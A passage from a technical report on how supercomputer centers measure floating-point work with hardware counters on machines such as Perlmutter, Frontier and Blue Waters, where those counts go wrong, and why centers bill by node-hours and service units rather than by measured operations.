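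The longer interval may also matter. Suppose a program spends five seconds on arithmetic, with 50% FP64 activity and 10% memory activity, and then five seconds moving data, with no arithmetic and 80% memory activity. One-second samples would show five compute-bound seconds, and the other five would either count as memory-bound or be removed by Austin and colleagues. A single ten-second average would show 25% FP64 activity and 45% memory activity, or 3.5 operations per byte, so the whole period would count as memory-bound. Averaging could have the opposite effect with other patterns.

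Including the 80 GB GPUs should have slightly narrowed the gap. Their faster memory lowers the balance point to about 4.8, so a sample can more easily count as compute-bound. The mix of jobs may also have changed in the eight months between the studies. Applying both methods to the same month of data would show how much each difference matters.

Both results are useful. If NERSC wants to know whether faster memory would speed up programs while they are calculating, it should leave out idle time, as Austin and colleagues did. It should also know how much time it left out, because faster memory won't help a GPU waiting for a file.

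### AI training on Nvidia's clusters

Neither study of Perlmutter reports an average fraction of peak performance, but Pedersen and colleagues report one for AI training on Nvidia's own clusters. AI training consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, the operation that brings Linpack close to peak.

Even so, training jobs averaged only about 20% of peak over two weeks, while Nvidia's reviewers considered 35–50% healthy. The training software calculated this figure from each model's design, and only about a fifth of the clusters' workloads reported it. Pedersen and colleagues wanted a measure that covered every job, so they used tensor activity corrected for clock speed.

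They first tested this measure on matrix multiplications of random sizes, for which they knew the exact number of operations. On the H100, the estimated fraction of peak was off by an average of 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the number format. The estimates were usually too high because the GPU splits a matrix into blocks of a fixed size and fills any incomplete blocks with zeros, and the counters include the arithmetic on those zeros. Suppose the blocks are 128 numbers wide and the result has 4,100 rows and columns. The GPU needs 33 blocks in each direction, enough for 4,224 rows and columns, so it does about 6% more arithmetic than the problem requires.

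They then compared the measure with the training software's figures for 608 production jobs on 8 to 5,888 H100s. The averages were nearly identical, at 25.0% and 25.1% of peak, but the two figures for a given job differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical value. The correlation was only 0.53, though excluding 82 jobs whose operations the training software had miscounted raised it to 0.78. The figures agreed better for large jobs, with an average difference below 5 points in every size group of 768 GPUs or more.

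The measure can help find faults. One team training a robotics model on 256 GPUs noticed that utilization was lower than expected. A profiler showed that someone had left a debugging option on, which made the GPUs wait for extra checks each time they exchanged data. Turning the option off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5.

Converting this measure into an operation count requires knowing the precision. The H100's tensor cores peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, twice that in FP8 (8-bit numbers) and half that in TF32. During one training run on 6,144 newer GPUs, the team sometimes switched from a mix of formats to a single 16-bit format. The number of operations per second stayed about the same, but the fraction of peak rose because the 16-bit peak is lower. Someone who saw only the tensor activity might have concluded that the GPUs were doing more arithmetic.

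### A record run on Frontier

The most carefully tuned simulations use GPUs far more steadily than the average job on Perlmutter. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) describes Frontier-E, which simulated the evolution of the universe with four trillion particles. The simulation ran for 196 hours on 9,000 nodes of Frontier, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory machine with four AMD GPUs per node.

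Frontiere and colleagues used AMD's profiler to count single-precision additions, multiplications, fused multiply-adds and functions such as square roots, instead of estimating operations from activity. To limit the work, they profiled one of the eight processes on each node, multiplied its count by eight and added up the counts for all nodes. They took the time from the slowest process.

| Measurement early in the simulation | Quadrillion FLOP/s | Share of peak |
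|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak, single precision | 1,720 | 100% |
| Fastest part of the program | 513.1 | 30% |
| Whole solver | 420.5 | 24% |

The 513.1 quadrillion in the paper's abstract is therefore the speed of only one part of the program. Even the lower figure covers only the solver, which took about 83% of the running time. Most of the rest went to analyzing the results and writing files. If the solver ran at that lower rate throughout, it performed about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That averages 20% of peak over all 196 hours, or slightly more if the analysis is included.

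Frontiere and colleagues' program spent 91% of its running time on the GPUs. They achieved this by keeping the data on the GPUs, hand-tuning the ten most demanding of about fifty GPU functions, and writing files in the background while the simulation continued. Few research groups can put that much work into one program. On Perlmutter, the average job used its GPUs for less than half of its running time, and the median job on more than 512 GPUs used them for about a fifth.

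The share of peak also depends on which peak is used. The paper uses the peak for ordinary single-precision instructions, but these GPUs can also pack two single-precision operations into one instruction, which doubles the peak. The solver reached about 12% of that higher peak.

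## How complete and accurate are the records?

In a test on Blue Waters, the counters came within 1% of the correct operation count. But counter data covered only 28% of the node-hours in the machine's first three and a half years of production. On some Intel processors, the floating-point counts were several times too high or missing.

### Two tests on Blue Waters

To check the counts, the staff needed programs whose work they could determine independently. Linpack is suitable because it counts its own operations and prints its speed at the end. Bauer and colleagues ran several Linpack jobs through the normal queue. In the example they describe, a single process on one node, Linpack reported 12.82 billion FLOP/s and the counters gave 12.9 billion, a difference of 0.6%. They attribute the gap to the program slowing slightly near the end, which one-minute averages don't show well.

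The memory-traffic test compared the counters with STREAM, a benchmark that moves a known amount of data. Four threads ran in one of the node's four memory areas and repeated the test 200 times. STREAM measured 11,625 million bytes per second, and the counters measured 11,356 million, which is 2.3% lower.

The Linpack test also covered the software that turns raw readings into rates and writes them to the database, so it showed that the whole chain worked. But both benchmarks are steady, well-understood programs, and neither shows what happens when the software loses a reading, a user changes the counters, or a job does its arithmetic on a GPU.

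On Blue Waters, 4,228 nodes had a GPU. The processor counters don't record a GPU's operations, so even a perfect set of readings would have left out much of the arithmetic on those nodes. Each GPU had a double-precision peak of 1.31 trillion FLOP/s, and together they provided about 5.5 quadrillion of the machine's peak of 13.3 quadrillion, or 42%. The monitoring software recorded only how busy the GPUs were and how much memory they used. It began collecting this data in January 2015 and lost several months of it that year.

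### 28% of node-hours

The researchers who analyzed Blue Waters' 4.6 million jobs from April 2013 to September 2016 also worked out how much data they were missing. White, Innus and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges of Workload Analysis on Large HPC Systems*, give the coverage of each source:

| Source | Share of jobs | Share of node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the program-launch command | 95% | 99% |
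| Other node data from LDMS, such as memory use | 71% | 70% |
| Hardware counters | 44% | 28% |
| Darshan, a tool that records file access | 14% | 14% |

Counter coverage is low mainly because collection began only on September 4, 2015, 29 months into the 42-month period. If the machine was equally busy throughout, about 31% of the node-hours came after that date, and the counters covered roughly nine tenths of those.

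The records cover a larger share of jobs than of node-hours because the covered jobs were smaller, averaging 76 node-hours compared with 151 for the rest.

Until January 5, 2016, the counters could also lose their settings while in use. A counter without the right setting may count a different event or nothing. Jones and colleagues checked the control registers and discarded the data when they found a wrong setting. The first four of the roughly thirteen months are therefore less reliable than the others.

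Missing records for a few large jobs can matter more than missing records for thousands of small ones, because the largest 3% of jobs on the nodes without GPUs used 90% of those nodes' hours. Jobs on more than 20,000 nodes were also the hardest to process. They needed too much memory for the normal procedure, so White and colleagues gave each processing task a whole node. The tasks still took 90 hours, nearly twice the machine's usual limit for a job.

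Having data for a job also doesn't guarantee a usable result. For the period after LDMS began collecting general node data in March 2014, Jones and colleagues report how often their software could produce a summary:

| Result | Million node-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Usable summary | 385.3 | 93.7% |
| Data files for fewer than 95% of the job's nodes | 10.9 | 2.7% |
| No data files for any node | 7.0 | 1.7% |
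| Too little data found when extracting the job's readings | 6.9 | 1.7% |
| Job too short | 0.9 | 0.2% |
| Recorded time too long | 0.2 | Under 0.1% |

A summary could count as usable with data missing from up to 5% of the nodes. If a job ran on 1,000 nodes and 960 of them have data, the missing data will hardly change the average memory use per node. But the total number of operations would be about 4% too low, unless the analyst scales it up by assuming that the other 40 nodes did as much work as the rest.

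### Corrupt lines and jobs from the 1970s

The LDMS files contained lines that broke off early, binary data in place of text, and impossible times. White and colleagues' software skipped any line it couldn't read. This may not affect an operation count, because the counter keeps running and the next good reading includes the operations from the skipped minute. However, losing the first or last reading of a job lowers its total.

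The scheduler's accounting log also had errors. Some jobs appeared to have started or ended in the 1970s, probably because Unix systems count time from the start of 1970 and display a missing time as a date near then. Other jobs were recorded as lasting many months, and some records didn't name the account to charge. During a scheduler update, the old and new versions overlapped and gave the same numbers to different jobs.

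Reused job numbers made it harder to match the launch command's log with other records. For some jobs, the log had entries dated up to 30 days before the job ran or up to 70 days after. Some of these entries belonged to other jobs, while others belonged to the right job but had the wrong time. Jones and colleagues found early entries for jobs that used 0.6% of all node-hours and late entries for jobs that used 0.8%. Duplicate job numbers affected 0.1%.

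The researchers could repair most of the errors in the accounting log from other information. When a job's start and end times were implausible, they used its running time, which the log stored separately. When the account was missing, they used the user's group. They also compared their results with the node-hours in a quarterly report to the National Science Foundation, and the figures for the 44 heaviest users mostly agreed.

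A lost operation count is much harder to replace, because a job's nodes and running time give only the maximum number of operations it could have performed. Analysts can reject readings that are physically impossible, such as a core completing many more clock cycles per second than its maximum clock speed allows. This test finds counts that are far too high, but a count that is too low looks the same as an accurate count from a slow program.

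Darshan and LDMS, two monitoring tools on Blue Waters, often disagreed about how much data a job wrote. For about 40% of the jobs that Jones and colleagues compared, one tool recorded writes and the other recorded none. Both tools recorded writes and agreed to within 20% for only 14% of the jobs. The tools may have tracked different kinds of file access, and a bug made LDMS undercount until January 2016. Such bugs are easier to find when two tools measure the same thing, but only the hardware counters recorded operation counts continuously.

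### Counters that start again from zero

The counters on Blue Waters are 48 bits wide, so they start again from zero after reaching about 2.8 × 10^14. If a reading is lower than the previous one, the software adds 2^48 to the difference:

operations = second reading − first reading + 2^48

Suppose a core's counter reads 2.8140 × 10^14 and, a minute later, 5 × 10^10. The counter resets to zero at 2^48, or about 2.81475 × 10^14, so the core performed roughly 1.25 × 10^11 operations in that minute, or 2.1 billion per second.

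Analysis software needs a counter's width to correct for restarts. White and colleagues wrote theirs for 64-bit values, because Linux's usual counter interface corrects the restarts and passes on a wider number. Blue Waters had stored the raw 48-bit values, so the team had to add a conversion step. Adding 2^64 instead of 2^48 would have inflated the total by about 1.8 × 10^19 operations per restart. TACC Stats stores each counter's width with the data, but according to TACC's documentation the stored files are uncorrected, so whoever analyzes them has to make the correction.

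A floating-point unit on Blue Waters can perform at most about 19.6 billion operations per second. At that rate, a core's counter would restart from zero every four hours. At a more typical 1 billion per second, it would take more than three days to restart. Reading the counter once a minute is enough to determine the number of restarts. With readings only at the start and end of a two-day job, a core at full speed could restart its counter about 12 times, and no one could tell how many restarts had occurred from those two readings alone.

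When another program resets a counter, the drop can look like the counter restarting from zero after reaching its maximum. If the program resets it at 1.0 × 10^14 and it reaches 1 × 10^10 by the next reading, the formula gives about 1.8 × 10^14 operations in a minute. An analyst can reject that figure because it is around 150 times what the core could have done. But if the counter was close to its maximum when the program reset it, the result could look plausible.

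### When a user's profiler takes over

On Blue Waters, users' profiling tools had priority over the center's monitoring. If a tool had changed a control register, the monitoring software recorded zeros for both the setting and the count.

The zero in place of the setting marks the data as missing. A core that did no arithmetic would have the normal setting and a count that did not change between readings. The faulty zeros in Perlmutter's GPU data had no such mark, so the researchers there had to discard every sample that looked like a faulty zero.

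Another program could change the register in the short gap between checking the setting and reading the count. Bauer and colleagues expected this to be rare and to produce at most one wrong value, which would look like a restart.

The missing period can be much longer than the profiling. The center normally restored its settings when the job ended, so if a user profiled the first ten minutes of a ten-hour job and the tool left its own settings behind, the center could lose the count for nearly the whole job. The monitoring software also had commands for pausing collection or choosing different events, which the center could make available to users. These commands made the software more useful for research, but a user with access to them could stop the operation count at any time.

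### Short jobs and shared nodes

Blue Waters took only one reading a minute, so its analysis software could produce useful statistics only for jobs that lasted more than three minutes on a single node or at least five minutes on several.

Jobs shorter than 30 seconds had almost no effect on the machine's totals. White and colleagues found that they used about 70,000 node-hours, or roughly 0.01% of the 548 million in their coverage table. Jones and colleagues suspect that most jobs under five minutes had something wrong with their scripts. But a short job can still use a lot of compute if it runs on many nodes. A 90-second job on 20,000 nodes uses 500 node-hours, as much as a ten-hour job on 50 nodes.

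When jobs share a node, a record of which job had which cores is enough to divide the operations between them, unless two jobs take turns on the same core. In that case the core's total is still right, but it can't be divided between the jobs. Blue Waters avoided this problem by giving each job whole nodes.

### Overcounting on Sandy Bridge

Some errors come from the processor itself. Much of Stampede, one of the Texas machines with TACC Stats, used Intel's Sandy Bridge processors. Their floating-point counters go up whenever the processor issues an instruction, even if the instruction can't finish because its data haven't arrived from memory. The processor then issues the instruction again, possibly several times, so the same instruction is counted more than once.

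In *Fluctuating FLOP count on Sandy Bridge*, a user of Intel's online forum describes a test program that performed 40 million operations, which should have taken 10 million vector instructions. When the program made 200,000 passes over short lists of 100 numbers, the count was very close to 10 million. When it made five passes over lists of 4 million numbers, the count rose to as much as 16.8 million, or 68% too high. The amount of arithmetic was the same both times, but the long lists didn't fit in the cache.

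The developers of PAPI, the counter library, tested a wider range of programs. Counts for highly optimized matrix multiplication were only 1–2% too high, and most other results were less than 15% too high. On STREAM, which constantly waits for memory, the counts were 2.8 to 6.5 times the true number. Two measurements that should have been identical differed by 0.2% to about 9%, which gives a rough idea of how much counts vary between runs.

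This kind of error makes slow programs look faster than they are. Suppose one program runs at 50 billion FLOP/s and another, which spends most of its time waiting for memory, runs at 5 billion. If the counters overstate the first by 2% and the second by a factor of five, the record would show 51 billion and 25 billion, so a tenfold difference would look like a twofold one. Dividing all the counts by a fixed number wouldn't help, because the error depends on how often and how long each program waits for data.

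Sandy Bridge also has too few counters for a full count of floating-point operations. It has up to eight kinds of floating-point instruction, but with hyper-threading on, each thread has only four programmable counters, and a system timer may take one of those. When the PAPI developers tried to count several kinds with one counter, the result looked more like the number of clock cycles, so they limited PAPI_FP_OPS on this chip to scalar instructions. A program that used only vector instructions could perform billions of operations and have a PAPI_FP_OPS count near zero. Its user would need PAPI's separate single- and double-precision events.

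These counters were mainly useful to centers for identifying the types of instruction and the precision each job used. The PAPI developers advise against treating the counts as an absolute measure of work, so any operation totals calculated from Stampede's records are doubtful, especially for memory-bound jobs.

### Missing events on Haswell

On Haswell, a later generation, Intel disabled the floating-point counters. A user asked on Intel's forum whether the company's monitoring tool could report FLOP/s on Haswell (GHui, in *[PCM] Support Gflops?*). John McCalpin, a performance specialist at TACC, replied that the hardware didn't provide the necessary information. He expected the next generation, Broadwell, to make it possible again if its new events worked correctly.

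Röhl and colleagues found a partial solution. Intel had documented an event that counted all AVX instructions (the 256-bit vector instructions), including those that only move data. By trying different settings, the researchers found one that counted calculations and only one type of data movement. Its largest error in tests with pure AVX code was 0.16%, but compilers often use that type of data movement, so counts for ordinary programs could be too high. The setting gave zero for programs that didn't use AVX, and the researchers found no way to count scalar or older vector instructions. It was also undocumented and might not work on later chips.

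Software can also cause gaps like these. On Nehalem, an earlier Intel generation, PAPI's standard event for counting floating-point operations returned zero for programs that used the older x87 instructions, according to *Nehalem PAPI_FP_OPS event*. Choosing different events could include those instructions.

| Processor | Floating-point count |
|---|---|
| AMD Interlagos (Blue Waters) | Counts completed operations; 0.6% from Linpack's own figure |
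| Intel Nehalem | PAPI's standard event gave zero for x87 programs |
| Intel Sandy Bridge | 1–2% too high for optimized matrix multiplication; 2.8 to 6.5 times too high for STREAM |
| Intel Haswell | No full count; AVX calculations only, through an undocumented setting |
| Intel Skylake | Counts completed instructions, which software must weight and add up |

A center that replaced Sandy Bridge processors with Haswell and later Skylake would have operation counts that were too high at first, then almost no counts, and finally good ones. A chart of its users' operations over those years would mostly reflect the changes in the counters.

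### Finding a bad job and calculating a bill

Support staff can work with data like these because they mostly look for large differences. If a job has seven nodes and uses only one, the other six will look idle even if every count is five times too high. Mistakes also do little harm. After a false alarm, a consultant looks at some charts and perhaps writes to the user. If the software misses a badly configured job, staff will probably have another chance to catch it when the user runs the program again.

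Intel describes the values of its hardware counters as "approximate and believed to be useful as relative guides for tuning software". Röhl and colleagues note that neither of the main makers of x86 processors guarantees that the counts are accurate or even repeatable.

Billing requires much more accuracy because it multiplies the count by a price. On Sandy Bridge, the forum user with the long lists would have paid up to 68% more than for the same arithmetic on short lists. Someone running a program like STREAM could have paid several times too much. Errors in both directions may cancel out in an average over thousands of jobs, but each user is billed only for their own jobs, where the errors may not cancel.

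The same kind of event can have different meanings on different processors, as the University of Texas at Austin's *Notes on the mystery of hardware cache performance counters* (2013) explains for cache misses. A center that charged per operation would therefore need to define and test that measure separately for each type of processor it owned, so that users knew exactly what they were paying for.

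The center would also need a rule for missing data, and each of the obvious choices has a drawback:

- If it charged nothing, users could save money by running a profiler or splitting their work into very short jobs.
- If it charged for the theoretical peak, the NWChem run on Blue Waters, which reached 3% of peak, would have cost about 32 times too much, possibly because of a fault in the center's own software.
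- If it estimated the count from the rest of the job or from similar jobs, the user would have to trust a number that nobody had measured.

Disputes over charges based on operation counts would be hard to settle. A user can check a charge for node-hours by noting when the job started and ended, but would need a separate measurement to check an operation count. On Blue Waters, starting a profiler that used the same registers would have interrupted the center's own count. A few programs, like Linpack, calculate how many operations they perform, but most don't.

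A center could fix some of these problems by reserving registers for its own count, preventing users from changing them, and taking extra readings at the start and end of every job. Reserving registers would leave users' profilers with fewer, or none, for finding out why a program is slow. No center could have made a Haswell processor count operations that Intel hadn't designed it to count.

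## What do centers charge for, and how are hours on different machines compared?

Most centers charge for the nodes a job holds and the time it holds them, so they can calculate a bill without counting any operations. The usual formula is

charge = nodes × hours × factor.

The factor may depend on the type of node, the job's priority or the demand for a particular queue. A program that covers several different machines may also use a benchmark to set a factor for each one, as the former US research program XSEDE did with Linpack. Its accounting therefore reflected the operations each machine performed in a benchmark run, not those performed by the user's job.

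### Current rules

NERSC, the center that runs Perlmutter, charges in node-hours. Its *QOSes and Charges* lists a machine factor of 1 for both CPU and GPU nodes. A second factor depends on the level of service that the user chooses when submitting the job. This factor is 1 for regular jobs and 2 for premium jobs, which have higher priority. The premium factor rises to 4 once a project has used 20% of its allocation on premium jobs. Regular jobs on at least 128 GPU nodes or 256 CPU nodes get a 50% discount. NERSC therefore charges less for a regular one-hour job on 256 CPU nodes (128 node-hours) than for one on 255 (255 node-hours).

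The formula counts all the nodes that the scheduler set aside for the job. NERSC charges 500 node-hours for a job that holds 100 nodes for five hours, even if the job runs on only one of them. The formula uses elapsed hours, so if the user asked for ten hours and the job ended after five, the project is charged for five.

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) has the same rules for Frontier. OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* gives the example of a job that holds six nodes for an hour, uses two processor cores on each, and is charged 6 node-hours. An older page, OLCF's *Resource Sharing on Commodity Clusters*, explains that the center charges for what a job makes unavailable to other users.

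The same principle applies when a project reserves nodes for a fixed period. OLCF charges 16,000 node-hours for a reservation of 2,000 Frontier nodes for eight hours, whatever runs on them. It monitors activity and cancels the reservation if activity stays below 50% for more than 30 minutes, but it doesn't use the activity to set the charge.

A reservation of that size could use up a small project's whole allocation. Projects in the center's discretionary program typically receive 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*. Under the ordinary rule, the charge for Frontier-E, the cosmological simulation that ran on 9,000 nodes for 196 hours, would be about 1.76 million node-hours.

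The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) used to charge in core-hours and now charges in node-hours (ALCF's *Change in Project Compute Allocation Unit (core-hours to node-hours)*). It normally gives each job whole nodes, but on Aurora, its largest machine, jobs can share 64 nodes for debugging and some nodes for visualization (ALCF's *Running Jobs on Aurora*).

TACC, the Texas center, charges in service units (SUs). On its Frontera machine, one SU is a node-hour at the standard rate, and the center sets the rate of each queue according to supply and demand (TACC's *Running Jobs*). The rate is 3 for nodes with Nvidia RTX GPUs and 2 for nodes with very large memory. It is 0.8 in a queue where the scheduler may cancel a job after an hour to make room for others. Jobs never share nodes, and every job pays for at least 15 minutes. In the center's own example, a job runs for one minute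 on two of the GPU nodes and costs

2 nodes × 0.25 hours × 3 = 1.5 SUs.

Without the minimum, it would cost 0.1 SUs.

The Czech center IT4Innovations hosts Karolina, a machine co-funded by EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing program. IT4Innovations' *Resource Accounting Policy* describes a change from "normalized core hours" to node-hours, with a separate budget for each machine and type of node. Jobs are charged for as long as they hold their nodes, whether or not they use them. A job that takes only some of the eight GPUs in a Karolina GPU node is charged GPUs × hours ÷ 8 node-hours.

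Other centers divide shared nodes in similar ways. On Perlmutter, a job that uses two of a node's four GPUs for ten hours is charged 5 node-hours. The US atmospheric research center NCAR charges a job on its Derecho machine for all 128 cores or all four GPUs of an exclusive node, but only for the cores or GPUs it requests on a shared node.

A job can also keep others off a node by taking up the node's memory. On one of its machines, the Illinois center that ran Blue Waters charges for a job's share of the cores or its share of the memory, whichever is larger (NCSA's *Running Jobs*). Each core comes with about 5.3 GB of memory, so a job that requests 8 cores and 106 GB is charged for 20 cores.

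| Center or program | Unit | Whole node, partly used | Shared node |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC, Perlmutter | Node-hour | Full charge | By fraction of the node |
| OLCF, Frontier | Node-hour | Full charge | Not in the charging rule |
| ALCF | Node-hour | Jobs normally get whole nodes | A few nodes on Aurora |
| TACC, Frontera | Service unit (weighted node-hour) | Full charge | No sharing |
| IT4Innovations, Karolina | Node-hour | Full charge | GPU nodes: by number of GPUs |
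| NCAR, Derecho | Core-hour or GPU-hour | Full charge | By cores or GPUs requested |
| ACCESS (US) | Credit, exchanged for the machine's own unit | Depends on the machine | Depends on the machine |

### One bill from start to finish

Suppose a project has 1,000 CPU node-hours left on Perlmutter. A user submits a job that needs three CPU nodes for up to six hours and chooses the "preempt" service. NERSC guarantees such a job two hours, after which the scheduler may stop it to make room for others. In return, CPU jobs pay half price after the first two hours. The bill comes about as follows:

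1. The scheduler gives the job three nodes at 09:00 and records their names and the time.
2. The program finishes at 13:00, and the scheduler records the end and takes the nodes back. The job has held them for four hours. The other two hours that the user requested cost nothing.
3. The first two hours are at full price: 3 nodes × 2 hours × 1 = 6 node-hours.
4. The next two hours are at half price: 3 nodes × 2 hours × 0.5 = 3 node-hours.
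5. The machine factor is 1, so the total is 9 node-hours.
6. NERSC finalizes the day's accounts early the next morning, and the project's balance falls to 991.

NERSC publishes an example with the same nodes and hours but applies the half rate to all four, which gives 6.0. That conflicts with the rule on the same page that the first two hours are charged at the full rate. The example may be older than the rule.

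The price would be different at other levels of service, although the program would do the same arithmetic:

| Service | Calculation | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun | 3 × 4 × 0 | 0 |
| Preempt | 3 × 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 × 0.5 | 9 |
| Regular | 3 × 4 × 1 | 12 |
| Premium | 3 × 4 × 2, or 3 × 4 × 4 | 24 or 48 |

Only projects that have used up their allocation can choose the free "overrun" service, which has the lowest priority. Argonne also lets such projects continue. Under ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*, large projects can keep using the regular queues for jobs that need at least 20% of the machine until they have used 125% of their allocation, except in the last month of the allocation year. Their other production jobs go to low-priority queues. So at both centers, an allocation affects how soon a project's jobs run more than how much the project can compute.

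### Separate budgets or a common unit

A center with several kinds of node can avoid comparing them by keeping separate budgets. On Perlmutter, CPU and GPU node-hours both have a factor of 1, but this doesn't mean they are worth the same, because a project can't exchange one for the other. The US Department of Energy also keeps budgets separate across centers in ALCC, one of its programs for large projects. DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* gives a separate maximum for each machine, such as 2 million node-hours on Frontier, 300,000 on Perlmutter's GPU nodes and 550,000 on its CPU nodes.

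Other centers charge for all their nodes in one unit, so they have to decide how many CPU node-hours a GPU node-hour is worth. The US national laboratory NLR publishes its prices next to the theoretical peak of each node (NLR's *System Resource Allocation Unit*):

| Kestrel node | Price per hour | Theoretical peak |
|---|---|---|
| CPU node | 10 units | 8.32 trillion FLOP/s |
| GPU node | 100 units | 245.42 trillion FLOP/s |

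The GPU node's hourly charge is ten times the CPU node's, but its peak is about 29.5 times as high. A program that reached the same fraction of peak on both would be charged only about a third as much per operation on the GPU node. But running time is what matters to the user. Suppose a program takes 30 hours on one CPU node, for a charge of 300 units. On a GPU node, the charge would be 200 units if the program took two hours, but 400 if it used the GPUs badly and took four.

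The Berlin center NHR@ZIB expresses all its prices in core-hours. It charges 96 or 192 core-hours for an hour on a standard node, depending on the processor. For an hour on a node with four Nvidia A100 GPUs it charges 600, although the node has far fewer than 600 cores, and for an hour on a single A100 it charges 150. The center also splits the four GPUs of some nodes into 28 smaller ones and charges 600 ÷ 28 ≈ 21.43 core-hours for an hour on each. Time on its nodes with Intel GPUs is free.

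The amount of computing in a core-hour depends on the processor, so core-hours at different centers are not directly comparable. NCSA charges 120 core-hours for an hour on an Nvidia H100, which is less than Berlin charges for an hour on the older and slower A100. The two centers have different processors, and each sets its rates for its own users.

### Service units and normalized units

Programs that span several centers need a common unit to add up the use of all their machines or to let a project move its budget between them. A single center has the same problem when it replaces a machine. NERSC once solved it by giving each machine a factor based on its typical performance relative to Franklin, a Cray XT4 whose factor was 1. The formula at that time multiplied the hours by this factor, the number of nodes, the cores per node and a factor for the queue.

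*Federating XDMoD to Monitor Affiliated Computing Resources* (Sperhac, Plessinger and colleagues, 2018) describes how XSEDE compared machines at many centers. The standard unit, the XD SU, was one CPU-hour on a "Phase-1 DTF" cluster, one of the first machines in XSEDE's predecessor, TeraGrid. For every other machine, the monitoring website XDMoD multiplied CPU-hours by a conversion factor derived from the machine's Linpack results.

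The normalized unit (NU) is a smaller unit on the same scale. One CPU-hour on the reference cluster equals 21.576 NUs. The two conversions are therefore

XD SUs = CPU-hours × conversion factor

NUs = XD SUs × 21.576.

Suppose a machine runs Linpack three times as fast per processor as the reference cluster, so its conversion factor is 3. A job that uses 1,000 CPU-hours on this machine has used 3,000 XD SUs, or 64,728 NUs. The figure is the same whether such a job multiplies matrices at 80% of peak or waits for memory at 2% of peak, because the Linpack result describes the machine and neither formula includes a measurement of the job.

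Because the factors came from Linpack, they suited some programs better than others. Suppose a new machine runs Linpack twice as fast per processor as the old one but has the same memory bandwidth per processor. A program limited by memory bandwidth would take about as long as before and use about the same number of CPU-hours, but each hour would count for twice as many XD SUs. A factor based on typical programs, like NERSC's, should reduce this problem, though it can't be right for every program either. Under NERSC's more recent policy, the factor takes into account both a machine's relative performance and its scarcity.

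ACCESS replaced XSEDE in 2022. It awards projects credits, which they exchange for time on particular machines at a set rate for each machine. At hypothetical rates of 1 credit per core-hour on one machine and 50 credits per GPU-hour on another, a project could exchange 10,000 credits for 10,000 core-hours on the first or 200 GPU-hours on the second. The project makes the exchange before it runs its jobs, so the rate can't depend on how many operations they perform. The center then deducts each job's usage from the project's balance in the machine's own unit.

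The manual for the ACCESS version of XDMoD still lists both the service units charged and the normalized units (NUs) provided. A chart of NUs shows machine time, weighted by how fast each machine can run Linpack, rather than computation performed.

### Which nodes, and from when to when

To justify a bill for node-hours, a center only has to establish which project the job belonged to, which nodes it held, when it started and ended, and which rate applied. The start and end records that Baer and Johnson load into their database contain all of these except the rate, which follows from the type of node and the queue. The center can also check the bills against each other. If jobs never share nodes, no node can appear in two jobs at the same time, and a day's jobs on 1,000 nodes can't add up to more than 24,000 node-hours before the center applies any charge factors.

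Users can look up the same facts. On Frontier, the scheduler's `sacct` command lists a user's jobs and the names of their nodes, and `showusage` shows the project's total usage up to the previous midnight. A job that starts on Tuesday and ends on Wednesday appears in the total on Thursday. Argonne's scheduler keeps records of finished jobs for only two weeks (ALCF's *Running Jobs using PBS*), but its accounting system, sbank, can show the nodes, duration and charge for much older jobs.

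Such a check takes one multiplication. ALCF's *sbank Example Commands* includes a job from February 2016 that held 2,048 nodes for 1 hour, 27 minutes and 54 seconds, or 1.465 hours. This should come to

2,048 × 1.465 ≈ 3,000 node-hours,

but the listed charge is 48,005.1 "node hours", which is 16 times as much. The other two charges in the list are too high by the same factor. They are evidently core-hours from a machine with 16 cores per node, left over from the time when Argonne charged in that unit. A user who knew only the nodes and the duration could have found the wrong label.

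Centers need to define a job's start and end times clearly, because several programs handle the job and each keeps its own record. On Blue Waters, Showerman, Klein and colleagues found in *Resource Management Analysis and Accounting* that the scheduler and the software that managed the nodes nearly always reported slightly different times. Both could also differ from the times on the user's output files. For a job on 1,000 nodes, a one-minute difference changes the bill by about 17 node-hours.

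Some charges on Blue Waters never reached the allocation database because the messages reporting them were lost on the network. The staff recovered them from the node-management software's log, although that log also had gaps. They then added times from Cray's program-launch system, combined all the sources into one entry per job, and set up alerts for jobs whose times differed too much between sources. They could do this because several systems independently recorded when each job ran.

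Centers also need rules for charging failed jobs. OLCF doesn't charge for a job that has no end record, for example because the system failed, but it does charge for one that crashed because of an error in the user's program. At Argonne's ALCF, a user whose job was affected by a system problem can request a refund by sending in the job number, the machine's name and the reason. ALCF's *Refund Policy* typically limits the refund to four hours of running time, because the center expects programs to save their state regularly. If a job on 1,000 nodes fails after ten hours, the project has used 10,000 node-hours and can usually get back at most 4,000.

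## Why are users not charged for measured operations?

No supercomputing center appears to have publicly explained why it doesn't charge by the operation. The most likely reason is that node time is scarcer than arithmetic. While a job holds its nodes, no one else can use them, however little the job computes, so a price per operation would undercharge the jobs that do the least with their nodes. Centers have documented this principle, and one has explained why its users must be able to predict their bills, but the other reasons are inferences.

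### The same nodes at an eighth of the price

Suppose two jobs each hold 100 Blue Waters nodes for 10 hours, or 3.6 million node-seconds. One runs the astrophysics program PPM at 75 billion FLOP/s per node, and the other runs the chemistry program NWChem at 9.7 billion, the average rates that the counters recorded for these programs. The jobs perform

PPM: 75 × 10^9 × 3.6 × 10^6 = 2.7 × 10^17 operations

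NWChem: 9.7 × 10^9 × 3.6 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^16 operations.

Now suppose the center switches to a price per operation and sets it so that the two jobs together still pay 2,000 node-hours:

| | PPM | NWChem |
|---|---|---|
| Charge by the node-hour | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Charge by the operation, converted to node-hours | 1,771 | 229 |

The NWChem job would cost about an eighth as much as the PPM job, although both made the same number of nodes unavailable to other users for the same time. The gap also depends on how the center weights operations of different precision. PPM uses single precision. If single-precision operations were charged at half the rate of double-precision ones, and NWChem did all its work in double precision, the NWChem job would cost about a quarter as much as the PPM job.

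Once a job has a node, each further operation adds only a little to the center's electricity bill, but each further hour takes an hour of computing away from some other project. A price per operation would therefore charge users for the operations, which add little expense, but not for the time they keep the node from others.

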